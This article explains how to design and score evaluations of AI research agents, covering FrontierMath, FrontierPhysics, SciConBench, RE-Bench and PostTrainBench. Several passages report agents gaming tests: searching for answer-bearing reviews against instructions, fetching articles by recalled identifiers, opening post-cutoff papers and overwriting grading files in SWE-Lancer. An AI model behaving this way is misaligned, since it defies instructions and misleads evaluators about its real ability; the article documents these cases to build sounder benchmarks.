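# Designing Open-Ended and Fine-Grained Evaluations of AI Agents for Research Tasks

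## What evaluations of research agents measure

An evaluation of a research agent measures how well an AI system does research, which involves choosing a question and a method, running experiments and writing up the findings. An *agent* is a language model with software that lets it use tools and act over many steps, unlike a chatbot that replies once. AI companies, universities, government institutes and independent groups run such evaluations, and policymakers and investors increasingly rely on the results.

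Most older tests of AI systems consist of questions with known answers, and the score is the share the system gets right. Research rarely fits that format. A project can take weeks, two competent people may approach it quite differently, and the result may be half right, or right for a bad reason. Designing tests that can score such work is a fairly new problem.

### The parts of an evaluation

In a hypothetical project, a researcher wants to know whether a small language model predicts new text better if its training data contain no duplicate documents. The researcher would remove the duplicates, train one model on the cleaned text and another on the original, compare the two on text that neither has seen, and write a short paper.

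To test this, an evaluator writes a *task*, which specifies the instructions, a collection of documents, limits (say, eight hours and one graphics processor) and the expected outputs (here, the code, the two trained models and a four-page paper). The model also needs a *harness*, which many authors call a scaffold. This is the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. Here it might include a command line, a Python interpreter and a file for notes. The model and harness together form the agent, so the same model in a different harness is a different agent and may do better or worse. A *run* is one attempt by one agent at the task, and its *log* records the agent's actions, the outputs of its tools and its visible reasoning.

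The evaluator then grades the work. A *verifier*, a program that checks outputs by fixed rules, can load both trained models and compute their error on the unseen text. Sometimes the evaluator also has a *reference answer*, a correct result she knows in advance. If she planted 4,000 duplicates in the collection, the agent should report 4,000. She has no such answer to the main question unless somebody has already done the experiment, and no simple program can check whether the paper's argument holds up. So she writes a *rubric*, a list of separately graded items, such as whether the agent trained both models for the same number of steps, whether it repeated the comparison with different random starting points, and whether its conclusion claims more than the results support. An expert or a *judge model* (a language model that grades outputs) can grade these items. She may also make one item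 a *necessary condition*, so that a paper whose figures do not match the log fails even if it is well written.

### Open-ended is not the same as fine-grained

An evaluation is open-ended when no reference answer exists and the agent must choose the method or the evidence. It is fine-grained when the score records more than success or failure. Either property can occur without the other, though people often treat them as one. The duplicates project, graded by rubric, has both. If the evaluator instead asked the agent to reproduce a published experiment and gave points for each stage, the test would be fine-grained but not open-ended.

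Two mathematics tests from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, cover the remaining combinations. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes 43 research-level problems with reference answers. The model can reason and run Python code within a limit of one million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and must then submit a small function that returns its answer, often an integer. This closed test has the coarsest possible score, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

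Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a set of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. There are no reference answers, and the agent must decide whether to prove or disprove each statement. The score is still pass or fail, because the agent must write its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the checker accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the trusted statement, from permitted axioms. In most other fields, no program can certify a result that nobody knew beforehand.

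### A closed test reaches its ceiling

FrontierMath Tier 4 is also a recent example of a hard test becoming less useful as models improve. The problem writers, mostly mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers, each spent some weeks on a short piece of research and turned the result into one automatically gradable question, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet also known as QbitAI. At the launch in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Across all runs, models had together solved three of the original 50 problems, relying on assumptions that were correct but poorly justified. Epoch suggested on its sample problems page that AI might be unable to solve some problems for decades.

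They lasted fourteen months. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 problems then in use, or 31%, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* put that model's Pro version at 38%. Meanwhile OpenAI found more errors in the problems than anyone had expected. Epoch used two language models to flag suspect items, had mathematicians go through them, and in June 2026 released a second version, with 12 Tier 4 problems corrected and 7 removed. Scores from before and after that date are therefore not strictly comparable. (The episode is a warning about reference answers in general: where the answer key is wrong, a model that gets the mathematics right scores zero.)

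Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected set, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which is consistent with 40 correct answers on the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private. Astra also solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. 量子位 specifies that "all solved" means each problem has been solved by some model in at least one run.

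Once the strongest models reach a test's maximum score, the test can no longer distinguish between them, and their scores don't show how well they would do on other tasks. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that Astra scored a record 170 for mathematics on Epoch's capabilities index but 164 for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Astra solved 2 of 68 Erdős problems in the same month.

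The drop from 97.6% to 3% reflects more than the difference between closed questions and open research. The Erdős problems are also harder, the agent has $300 to spend on each, and it must formalize its result as well as find it. For an Erdős conjecture that an OpenAI model had resolved earlier, Epoch AI reports an ordinary proof of 18 pages and a Lean version of 1.2 million lines. The Lean version is so long mainly because it includes a full derivation of a deep theorem that the paper could cite. Some of the 66 failures may be due to the formalization requirement or the budget limit.

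### Five levels of evaluation

Saturation of this kind has pushed evaluators towards longer and messier tests. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) arranges the resulting range of tests in five levels, from automated tests that take little effort to laborious ones. Most of the examples and weaknesses below come from the companion essay of the same title.

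| Level | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn questions and answers | MMLU, GPQA (exam-style questions) | Mostly multiple choice, which is not how people use models; largely saturated |
| Open-ended chat | WildBench, Arena-Hard-Auto | Short exchanges only |
| Agent benchmarks that score the outcome | SWE-bench (repairs to real software), WebArena (tasks on websites) | No information on how the agent got there |
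| Agent benchmarks with log analysis | METR's time horizon, the UK AI Security Institute's transcript analysis | Still a sandbox with predefined tasks |
| Open-world evaluations | An agent running a small shop; agents writing a C compiler | Hard to reproduce, and poor for comparing agents |

The same task can fall at different levels depending on how it is graded. In OpenAI's GDPval, a set of long professional tasks, experts grade the work by hand, which puts it close to the open-world end. Most published results come from GDPval-AA, which uses a language model as the grader and is much more like an outcome-only benchmark.

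Kapoor and colleagues give five dimensions for the last level, open-world evaluation, instead of a definition. An evaluation is more open-world the more it takes place among live users, services or platforms; the longer the task would take a person (days or weeks, not minutes or hours); the fewer tasks it has, so that someone can inspect each one closely; the more freely humans may step in when the agent hits an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested; and the more the findings rest on reading logs instead of on an average score. No single dimension is decisive. They count the compiler experiment as open-world even though it ran in a sandbox, because it was one very long task with human intervention and a qualitative assessment.

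Open-world in this sense differs from open-ended. The Erdős test is open-ended, but it runs offline, on 68 tasks, without human help, and ends in a pass or a fail. Conversely, when these researchers had an agent publish an app on Apple's App Store, the setting was live, but the only criterion for success was whether the app appeared there.

### Construct validity

A concern about *construct validity*, the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure, motivates the move along these levels. A score on a benchmark (a fixed suite of tasks with a common scoring rule) is a proxy for something decision-makers care about more, such as whether an agent could complete a project. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the score can overstate or understate that ability.

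Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks overestimate ability, largely because any task specified precisely enough to test can also be trained on. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at automatically checkable tasks, and those tasks have come to look much like benchmarks. At least one leading evaluation platform, Harbor, is also a training platform. Keeping the test questions private has limited benefit if the training questions closely resemble them. Benchmarks also leave out the messiness of real work, such as vague requests and environments that nobody designed. In software, for example, Kapoor and colleagues note that project maintainers would reject most of the SWE-bench solutions that pass the benchmark's tests.

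Evaluations underestimate agents for more practical reasons. An agent that could do the task may fail because it meets a CAPTCHA or a rate limit. A person could clear such an obstacle quickly, but not across hundreds of tasks. The compiler experiment cost about $20,000, and a suite of several hundred tasks at that price would be too expensive. Benchmark designers therefore keep tasks short and budgets low, and never see what an agent would do with more time or money.

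In a test of scientific work covered in The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research*, question scores overstated models' ability on one research project and understated it on another. The test had 1,125 questions tied to 43 scenarios from actual research, as well as eight whole projects. GPT-5 scored 0.86 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but between 0.60 and 0.75 on the new questions, depending on the field. Later models have overtaken GPT-5, and its scores matter less now than the mismatch between question scores and project results. Models that scored well on questions about planning chemical syntheses proposed syntheses that did not work. Yet three models that did badly on questions about transition metal complexes found the best complexes among millions of candidates.

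A correct answer on FrontierMath Tier 4 earns one point however the model reached it, so the score may not reflect the ability a problem was meant to test. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Jay Pantone, a mathematician who wrote several of the problems, judged early AI solutions to two of his problems valid but found that they used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. He also wrote the last problem to be solved, and said the model's approach to that one was close to his own.

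### Best, average and dependable performance

Even a valid score has to measure the quantity the evaluator is interested in. That may be what an agent can do at its best, what it does on average, or what people can depend on it to do.

Two standard measures of performance over repeated runs are *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* runs at a task succeeds, and *pass^k*, the probability that all *k* succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k = *p*^*k*. Two agents can both average 50% even though one always solves the same half of the tasks and the other has an even chance on every task. The first has a pass@4 and a pass^4 of 50% each, while the second has a pass@4 of about 94% and a pass^4 of about 6%. The second agent is far better for a search in which one success is enough, but it is close to useless for unsupervised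 work.

Real agents fall somewhere between. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in the easier tiers in one run, 35% in at least one of two, and 46% in at least one of 32. If it had had the same 29% chance on every problem, two runs would have solved about 50%. So GPT-5's chances differed greatly from problem to problem, and on many they were near zero. Epoch ran it 100 more times on each of ten randomly chosen unsolved problems, and it solved none of them. Together, all the models and runs on file solved 57% of the problems at least once. Epoch recommends the 29% figure to anyone who wants to use a model on such problems, and treats the 57% as a hint of what later models will do routinely. When a later model improves, gains on problems that some model had already solved point to better reliability, and gains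 on the rest point to new ability.

The Erdős problems show the same split at much greater expense. The official test, with one run per problem, cost roughly $20,000 and gave the 2 of 68 result. Epoch then made more attempts with larger budgets and varying setups. After more than $220,000 in all, Astra had solved five problems at least once. It succeeded in six of six attempts on one problem, four of four on another, and two of four, one of three and one of three on the rest. These fractions are rough because the conditions varied, but one run per problem could not have distinguished dependable successes from lucky ones.

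By October 29, 2026, Epoch AI counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved, with or without AI, many of them through a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. A list of solved problems is good evidence of what is possible, but it gives no success rate because it leaves out failed attempts. For this reason, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) hold in *FrontierMath Erdős* that such demonstrations fall short of a systematic study.

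Each of these aims needs its own design. To find the best case, an evaluator picks a few demanding tasks, spends freely, allows many attempts and lets people clear incidental obstacles, while recording the cost and every intervention. The results cannot be used to rank agents, because two runs of one agent can differ more than two agents do. To measure average performance, the evaluator needs many tasks that represent the work in question, and must give every agent the same harness and budget and no help. Measuring dependable performance is also expensive, because the evaluator must run the same task repeatedly, vary details that should not matter, and attend to the worst results as much as to the mean. Kapoor and colleagues write that only average performance calls for large samples, which is fair as a contrast with best cases, but measuring dependability takes many runs too. This expense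 is hard to avoid, because agents do not necessarily become more dependable as their average performance improves. In earlier work that Kapoor and colleagues summarize, several of them found that agents' reliability had improved much more slowly than their average accuracy.

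## Turning a research problem into a task

Before an agent starts, the evaluator has to decide how much of the project to specify. The test won't measure any skill that her instructions make unnecessary. In the project on duplicate documents, she could give the agent the question, the method and the measure of success, or she could give it only the documents and ask it to find something worth knowing about them.

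### From a fixed metric to a free choice of question

The most constrained research tasks give the agent a working method and a number to improve. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes tasks in which the agent tries to beat the score of a published machine-learning method that people have already reproduced. To do well, the agent must find the method's weaknesses and choose its experiments sensibly. It does not have to decide what to measure, which is the harder part in much of science. The agent may also raise its score through shortcuts. A pilot on unprepared code exposed some, so the final design keeps the test data out of the agent's reach and has a separate agent compute the score.

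In a reproduction task, such as those in OpenAI's PaperBench, the agent tries to obtain a published result again. This takes careful reading, competent programming and some skill at filling in what the paper leaves out. But *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke et al., 2026) points out that an agent with the publication in hand already has the question and much of the method for answering it. Replication with new data leaves some of the judgement to the agent. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* describes ReplicatorBench, a test in the social and behavioural sciences in which the agent must commit to an analysis plan before running the analysis, then decide what the result means for the original claim.

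A third kind of task gives the agent a research direction but not the steps, much as a supervisor briefs a new doctoral student. The agent has to find the relevant literature, pick a method and check its own results. FrontierPhysics, a set of 56 physics tasks released in November 2026, uses tasks of this kind. Somebody has already done each project, so the evaluator has a reference answer, and the agent doesn't have to judge whether the problem is worth solving or can be solved.

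Nobody can guarantee that an open question has a solution. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of unsolved mathematics problems, some of which probably have no solution the test could accept, because a program can often check only one side of a statement. For instance, it can confirm that an example has some property, but not that no such example exists. Epoch AI retires a problem once an AI system or a person solves it, and publishes no percentage scores. The agent needs persistence and a sense of when an approach is hopeless, but it doesn't need to judge whether the question matters, because mathematicians have already vouched for that.

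An agent that chooses its own question uses the whole range of research skills. The Center for Open Science plans a later phase of this kind, in which agents propose, design and carry out new studies. The results are hard to compare, though, because agents that pick different questions have in effect taken different tests, and an agent can look good by picking an easy question.

### One question at three levels of detail

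One FrontierPhysics task concerns a row of strontium atoms in a laser beam. The laser can lift each atom into a highly excited state, but an excited atom tends to stop its neighbours from becoming excited. As the experimenter changes the laser's detuning (how far its frequency is from the one the atoms respond to), the row switches from a disordered arrangement to one in which excited and unexcited atoms alternate. The agent must find the critical detuning at which a long row would switch, but its simulated apparatus can only measure rows of three atoms or fewer.

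A very detailed version of the task, invented here from the solution that You and colleagues outline, might read:

> Measure the apparatus and build a second-order model of the chain, because the first-order model is too crude at these settings. Simulate chains of up to about 30 atoms. Multiply the order in the middle of each chain by sin(π/(*L* + 2))^(−1/8), where *L* is its length. Find where the curves for lengths *L* and *L* + 4 cross, and extrapolate the crossings with a curve, not a straight line.

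The real instructions, much condensed, come to this:

> Find the critical detuning of this chain, which has open ends and operates where neighbouring atoms block each other. Judge order by the central pair of atoms. You will need a model you can simulate at large sizes. Work out from the literature what kind of transition this is, how order should depend on the chain's length, and which method and sizes will give the required precision.

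And an invented version with too little detail:

> Here is a simulator of some atoms in a laser beam. Find out where they change phase and write a paper about it.

The first version tells the agent how to correct for the chain's open ends, which disturb the middle of a short chain. The factor with the sine makes this correction, while the simpler factor *L*^(1/8) ignores the ends. Between lengths 7 and 11, the correct factor grows by 4.6% and the simpler one by 5.8%, which is enough to shift the point where the curves cross. Knowing to look for such a correction is a large part of the project, so an agent that receives the formula has little left to do except program.

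The third version marks sound work as wrong. An agent might vary the laser's strength instead of its detuning, measure order in another reasonable way, or stop at 5% precision when the verifier requires 1%. A physicist could defend each of these choices, and the agent cannot find out that the evaluator wanted something else.

You et al. address the first error with a rule that instructions should leave out whatever a competent researcher would know or could work out. By the same reasoning, instructions should include what even a competent researcher could not work out, such as units, conventions and the required precision. The rule can be hard to apply, as in the strontium task, where GPT-6 Astra failed all three runs. The reviewers blamed it for taking more measurements than would be practical in a real laboratory, skipping calibration and mishandling the open ends, but conceded that the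 remark about neighbours blocking each other was unclear. The task's author had meant the remark as a signal to simplify the model accordingly or to discard measurements that broke this blocking rule.

Evaluators often have to ask whether an agent failed because it lacked expertise or because the instructions were unclear. Reviewers attributed 26% of Astra's failed runs at least partly to not following instructions, and in many of these the task's author thought the meaning would be clear to a human expert. Finding out requires having other experts attempt the task from the same instructions, which is expensive when the task represents weeks of work.

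### How FrontierPhysics built its tasks

You et al. relied on people who had done the research themselves. Each contributor had to supply a timeline and evidence that they had carried out the project, such as a paper or patent, and the work had to have taken at least two weeks. The average was about 270 days per task. Contributors reported more than 8,000 hours in total, or roughly 143 hours per task. That is about three and a half working weeks, so most of the 270 days must be elapsed time rather than labour.

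The organizers first rejected submissions that appeared to be purely AI-generated. A domain reviewer then checked that the instructions were not over-specified and that the rubric contained insights only someone who had done the research would have. Most of these reviewers were doctoral students or PhD holders, and all had submitted tasks that had passed the first check. Contributors also had to run strong agents on the task at least three times and analyse the failures. The reviewer searched the logs of these runs for good work that the grader had rejected and bad work that it had accepted. Common faults were ambiguous wording and unjustified numerical tolerances, which failed agents whose physical model was correct.

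Six physicists made the final decisions. Of 182 submissions they accepted 56, or 31%, from 42 contributors.

Even so, some tasks still had faults. You and colleagues warn that a contributor can make a task look hard by writing tests so strict that an expert's correct solution would fail. To look for such cases, contributors and organizers read the logs of all 168 Astra runs. They concluded that nine failed runs should have passed, eight because of the task's design and one because the judge model made a mistake. Counting these as passes raises Astra's total from 25 to 34, or from 14.9% to 20.2%. In one of the nine runs, the agent's calculations were right but its program crashed because the instructions required too large a grid. In another, the grader penalized the agent over a convention that the instructions had left ambiguous. The organizers fixed the faulty tasks and repeated or regraded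 the affected runs. They could check only Astra's runs this closely, so similar errors may remain in the other agents' scores.

### Contamination

Even a well-specified task fails as a test if the agent can get the answer from its training data or from a search during the run. This problem, called *contamination*, is an old one for question-and-answer tests. When researchers rebuilt a school mathematics test with new questions in 2024, accuracy fell by up to 8%. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey that reports this result, argues that the risk is greatest for reproduction and discovery tasks because their targets come from published papers that models have very likely seen in training. FrontierPhysics is also partly exposed, since contributors had published the research behind 18 of its tasks. In one run, Astra tried to open papers published after the task's literature cutoff.

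The simplest defence is to use unpublished questions. Epoch AI has made only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems public. But outsiders cannot check secret problems, and secrecy is rarely complete. OpenAI, for example, funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

Another defence is to generate new data with an answer built in. In one task from *AutoSciBench* (2026), the agent receives simulated fragments of DNA that supposedly belong to one genome, and must find the one that comes from elsewhere. The program that generates the data makes the foreign fragment's sequence resemble the rest, but the agent can still identify it from how often it appears across samples and how it links to other fragments. No paper contains the answer, because the data was created for the task. But an agent can discover only what the designer thought to include.

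Evaluators can also build tasks from newly published material, which works until the next generation of models trains on it. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) built SciConBench from Cochrane reviews, which pool the available studies on a medical question and draw a conclusion from them. The agent receives the question, searches the web for evidence and writes a one-paragraph conclusion. The benchmark had grown to 9,214 questions by October 2026. The main comparison used 268 reviews published after every tested model's training cutoff.

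This guarded against models learning the answers in training, but agents could still find them through search. Jung recounts that the logs showed agents looking for the Cochrane reviews, although their instructions told them not to. The team responded with a "clean room", a harness that inspects everything the search tools return. It removes pages from Cochrane's sites, pages that mention Cochrane or the review's title, and search results from after the review's publication. In a manual check of 150 tool outputs, about 93% of what the filter blocked was a real leak, and it caught about 97% of the leaks. The leaks it missed were indirect, such as news coverage of a review. One agent, running DeepSeek V4 Pro, also recalled a review's identifier and used it to fetch the article from a public database, until the team blocked that route.

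To score a conclusion, a judge model splits it into single facts and compares them with the review. Precision is the share of the agent's facts that the review supports, multiplied by one minus the share that it contradicts. Recall is the share of the review's key facts that the agent covers. If an agent states ten facts, and the review supports six and contradicts one, its precision is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If it covers four of the review's ten key facts, its recall is 0.40. The final score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which here is 0.46.

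| Agent | No tools | Open search | Clean room |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | – | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| sonar-reasoning-pro | – | 0.392 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |

Every system in the main comparison scored lower in the clean room, by between 0.020 and 0.172. Sonar-reasoning-pro beat both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 with open search but fell well below both in the clean room. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost nearly all its gain from tools. These are 2025 models. Newer ones do better, but the best clean-room score Jung and colleagues report for them is 0.411, from GPT-6.1 Sol.

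Jung and colleagues conclude that much of the open-search performance came from retrieving the answer. This probably doesn't account for the whole drop, because the filter also removes some legitimate evidence, which may be why GPT-5.1 did worse in the clean room than with no tools at all. The agents also didn't simply copy what they found, since the reviews' own conclusions score 0.95 under the same procedure and no agent came near that.

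Whether to use the clean room also depends on what the test is for. A doctor who wants the best available answer should look up the Cochrane review, and an agent asked for that answer should do the same. The clean room suits an evaluator who wants to know whether agents could write such a review where none exists.

### Finding defective tasks

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two requirements for a sound task. *Task validity* means an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability in question. *Outcome validity* means the grader reports success if and only if the agent has completed the task. Suppose the 4,000 planted duplicates in the hypothetical project all have file names ending in "copy". An agent could then find them without comparing any texts, so the task would lack task validity. If the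 verifier checks only that the agent reports 4,000, an agent that deletes the wrong 4,000 documents will pass, so the check lacks outcome validity.

Real benchmarks have had both faults. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, agents could overwrite the files that graded them and score 100% without solving anything. KernelBench, a test of programs for graphics processors, varied the numbers it gave each program but not their shape or layout in memory, and so overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. Benchmarks can also understate performance. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, changes to live websites broke 13 of 46 browser tasks, which understated one agent's performance on that section by 28 points. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven, problems with outcome validity in seven, and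 gaps in reporting in all ten.

The checklist based on these lessons covers both tasks and outcomes. For each task, evaluators should freeze the environment, clear away leftovers from earlier runs, keep the answers out of the agent's reach, verify the reference answers, and write a program that solves the task to prove that a solution exists. They should also investigate odd results from pilot runs. If agents keep failing an easy task, it may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard tasks, there may be a shortcut. The outcome checks depend on what the agent produces. For example, evaluators should have evidence that a judge model's judgments match people's, and they should use numerical scores that an agent cannot raise without doing the work.

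Simple checks can find serious errors in a benchmark. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer service, because the designers had included impossible requests and counted an unchanged database as success.

A task based on an open question can't meet the whole checklist, since nobody can write a program that solves an unsolved problem. Formal proof checking doesn't remove the difficulty, because the formal statement may be easier than the conjecture it stands for. An agent could then prove the statement without cheating, and the checker would accept the proof. Of the 68 Erdős problems in Epoch AI's test, 50 came with formal statements from a Google project. Epoch AI had AI write the other 18 and warned that errors may exist.

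Wrong reference answers are harder to find than broken software, because finding them takes someone who can solve the problem. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported suspected fatal errors in about a third of all problems. The June release addressed errors in 42% of the original problems (147 of 350), according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1–3, and the remaining changes were in Tier 4. Physics benchmarks have similar problems. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts regrade leading benchmarks. Many apparent failures came from grader errors, wrong reference solutions or ambiguous questions, according to a summary by You and colleagues.

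Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board on the corrected FrontierMath, while the ranking of models stayed similar. This is roughly as expected, since a wrong answer key penalizes every strong model. Such errors affect comparisons between models much less than claims about what models cannot do. Epoch's 2025 finding that all models combined had solved 57% of the problems in the easier tiers looked like evidence of a limit on their ability. However, 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers have since been found defective, which leaves 57% sound. The match may be a coincidence, but some of the problems that seemed beyond the models were probably faulty.

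## Scoring results that can be measured

Some research tasks produce a number that a verifier can calculate with little compute, such as the error of a trained model or the running time of a program. Averaging an error of 1.45 on one task with a running time of 25 seconds on another would be meaningless, so evaluators first convert both to a common scale.

### From a raw number to a score

Suppose an agent must lower the loss of a small language model, which is a measure of how badly the model predicts text. The code supplied with the task reaches a loss of 1.60, an expert's solution reaches 1.40, and the agent gets to 1.45. Its normalised score is

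(result − starting value) / (reference value − starting value) = (1.45 − 1.60) / (1.40 − 1.60) = 0.75.

The agent has made three quarters of the expert's improvement. The formula also works when higher numbers are better, because the signs cancel. The evaluator can count any result worse than the starting one as 0, since the agent could have returned the original code unchanged.

This version gives the same credit for each 0.01 reduction in loss, which is wrong when improvement is better measured by ratios. For example, if a program takes 100 seconds and the expert's version takes 10, an agent that reaches 25 seconds scores 75/90 = 0.83. An agent that reaches 5 seconds, twice as fast as the expert, scores only 95/90 = 1.06. On a logarithmic scale, they score log(100/25)/log(100/10) = 0.60 and log(100/5)/log(100/10) = 1.30, and each halving of the time adds the same amount to the score.

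Loss often needs a logarithmic scale too, because the last improvements are usually the hardest. Loss can't fall to zero, since text is partly unpredictable, so the evaluator first subtracts an estimate of the lowest possible loss. If that estimate is 1.30, the agent above has cut the excess loss from 0.30 to 0.15 and the expert has cut it to 0.10. The agent's result then scores log(2)/log(3) = 0.63 instead of 0.75.

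A score above 1 means that the agent beat one reference solution on one metric. It doesn't mean that the agent is better than people at the task, because that solution may be a quick attempt by one person or the best work of a large team.

### RE-Bench and the effect of time

RE-Bench, which Wijk and colleagues at the research group METR released in 2024, applied this kind of scoring to seven problems in machine-learning engineering. The agent had to:

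- speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model, without changing what the script does;
- write a fast program for a graphics processor;
- repair a language model with scrambled word representations;
- predict the best design for a large training run from small experiments;
- build a language model from a restricted set of mathematical operations;
- train GPT-2, an old and small model, to answer questions;
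- write a harness with which another model solves programming problems in the language Rust.

METR also had 61 human experts make 71 eight-hour attempts. The experts improved on the starting solution in 82% of attempts but matched or beat the reference solution in only 24%, so a score of 1 on RE-Bench was well above what a typical expert achieved in that time.

Whether people or agents scored higher depended on the time allowed. With two hours per problem, the best agents of 2024 scored about four times as high as the experts, probably partly because a person spends much of that time understanding the code, while an agent can test many ideas. The experts made better use of extra hours. With eight hours they were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, divided among several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the best agent.

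The longer budgets also involved taking the best of several attempts, which can raise a score a lot. If an agent has a 10% chance of scoring 0.8 on each attempt and otherwise scores 0, its average score is 0.08. Its chance of at least one success in 16 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%, so its expected best score is 0.65. This is equivalent to pass@k for a continuous score. It is a fair measure if the agent can see its scores and choose which attempt to submit, as an engineer would.

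Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) uses RE-Bench in this way. Google ran five of the seven problems, leaving out two that need internet access. It collected 24 two-hour attempts at each problem, repeatedly drew samples of 16 (32 hours in total), and took the highest score in each sample. For the problem about predicting a large training run, it used the average score instead, because the agent cannot see its score and so cannot pick its best attempt.

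Gemini 3 Pro scored roughly twice as high as Google's earlier Gemini 2.5 models on that problem and on the fine-tuning script, and about the same on the other three. Its overall score was well below the level at which Google would investigate whether the model could automate AI research. Stronger models have appeared since November 2025, so the result is a poor guide to what current models can do. Google's reasoning is also more reliable for low scores than for high ones, because the problems cover only a small part of a researcher's job. An agent that fails at them is unlikely to automate a research team, but an agent could do well on all of them and still be unable to do the rest of the job.

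### Medals, reproduced values and speed-ups

Other benchmarks compare agents with something besides a single expert solution, and *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes several. MLE-bench compares agents with the human leaderboards from 75 past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. The main score is usually the share of competitions in which the agent would have won a medal. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 system with an elaborate harness that reached medal level in up to 47% of the competitions.

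Medals make very different metrics comparable, but they depend on who entered the competition. A tiny gain in accuracy can decide whether an agent gets a medal in a crowded competition, while a mediocre method may win one against weak entrants. A medal count also omits how far the agent was from the medal threshold, which the normalised score preserves.

In CORE-Bench, the agent receives the code and data of a published study and must reproduce its results. The evaluator compares the agent's results with known values, so a better method earns no extra credit. Code with random steps gives slightly different numbers each time, so the evaluator also has to set a tolerance. One way is to run the original code several times and measure the spread.

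Anthropic measures how much its Claude models can speed up a piece of training code. It reports that the speed-up grew from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. How large this improvement looks depends on the scale. The speed-up became about 17 times larger, but the share of running time saved rose only from 67% to 98%, and the number of times the running time was halved rose from 1.6 to 5.7. A large speed-up is possible only if the starting code is inefficient, and making training code 52 times faster doesn't make the whole research process 52 times faster.

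### PostTrainBench and the choice of starting value

PostTrainBench tests whether an agent can do post-training, the stage of development that turns a model that only continues text into a useful assistant. The agent receives a small base model, a target test, one GPU and ten hours. It has internet access but no starter code or training data, and must choose its own method. Four base models and seven tests make 28 combinations. Rank and colleagues compare the agent's results with those of the versions of the same four models that the models' developers trained to follow instructions.

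They weight each test by 1 / (developers' score − base score) and take a weighted average. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, against 7.5% for the untrained base models and 51.1% for the developers' versions. Because of the weights, the overall normalised score, (23.2 − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5) = 0.36, is exactly what one gets by normalising each test separately and taking a plain average. The published scores, in per cent, show where the 0.36 comes from:

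| Test | Base models | Claude Opus 4.6 | Developers' versions | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 1.5 | 75.9 | 85.0 | 0.89 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 8.5 | 25.5 | 36.2 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4 | 41.0 | 87.0 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench-Easy (health advice) | 9.5 | 18.8 | 43.3 | 0.28 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8 | 24.7 | 71.5 | 0.20 |
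| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.0 | 29.2 | 0.12 |
| ArenaHard-Writing (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.8 | 70.2 | 0.09 |

Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page describes the combined score as a measure of broad competence in post-training. This somewhat overstates the score's breadth, since function calling alone accounts for more than a third of Opus 4.6's gain.

The normalised GPQA score of 0.61 also overstates the agent's progress. The agent's models scored 25.5% on these multiple-choice questions, and random guessing would give 25%. The base models scored only 8.5% because they often failed to answer in the required format. If chance were the starting value, the normalised score would be 0.04. The overall result has the same problem, because base models average 18.1% without any training if the prompt includes a few worked examples. Measured from there, the agent covered about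 15% of the distance to the developers' versions, not 36%. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers. Going further probably requires more advanced training methods.

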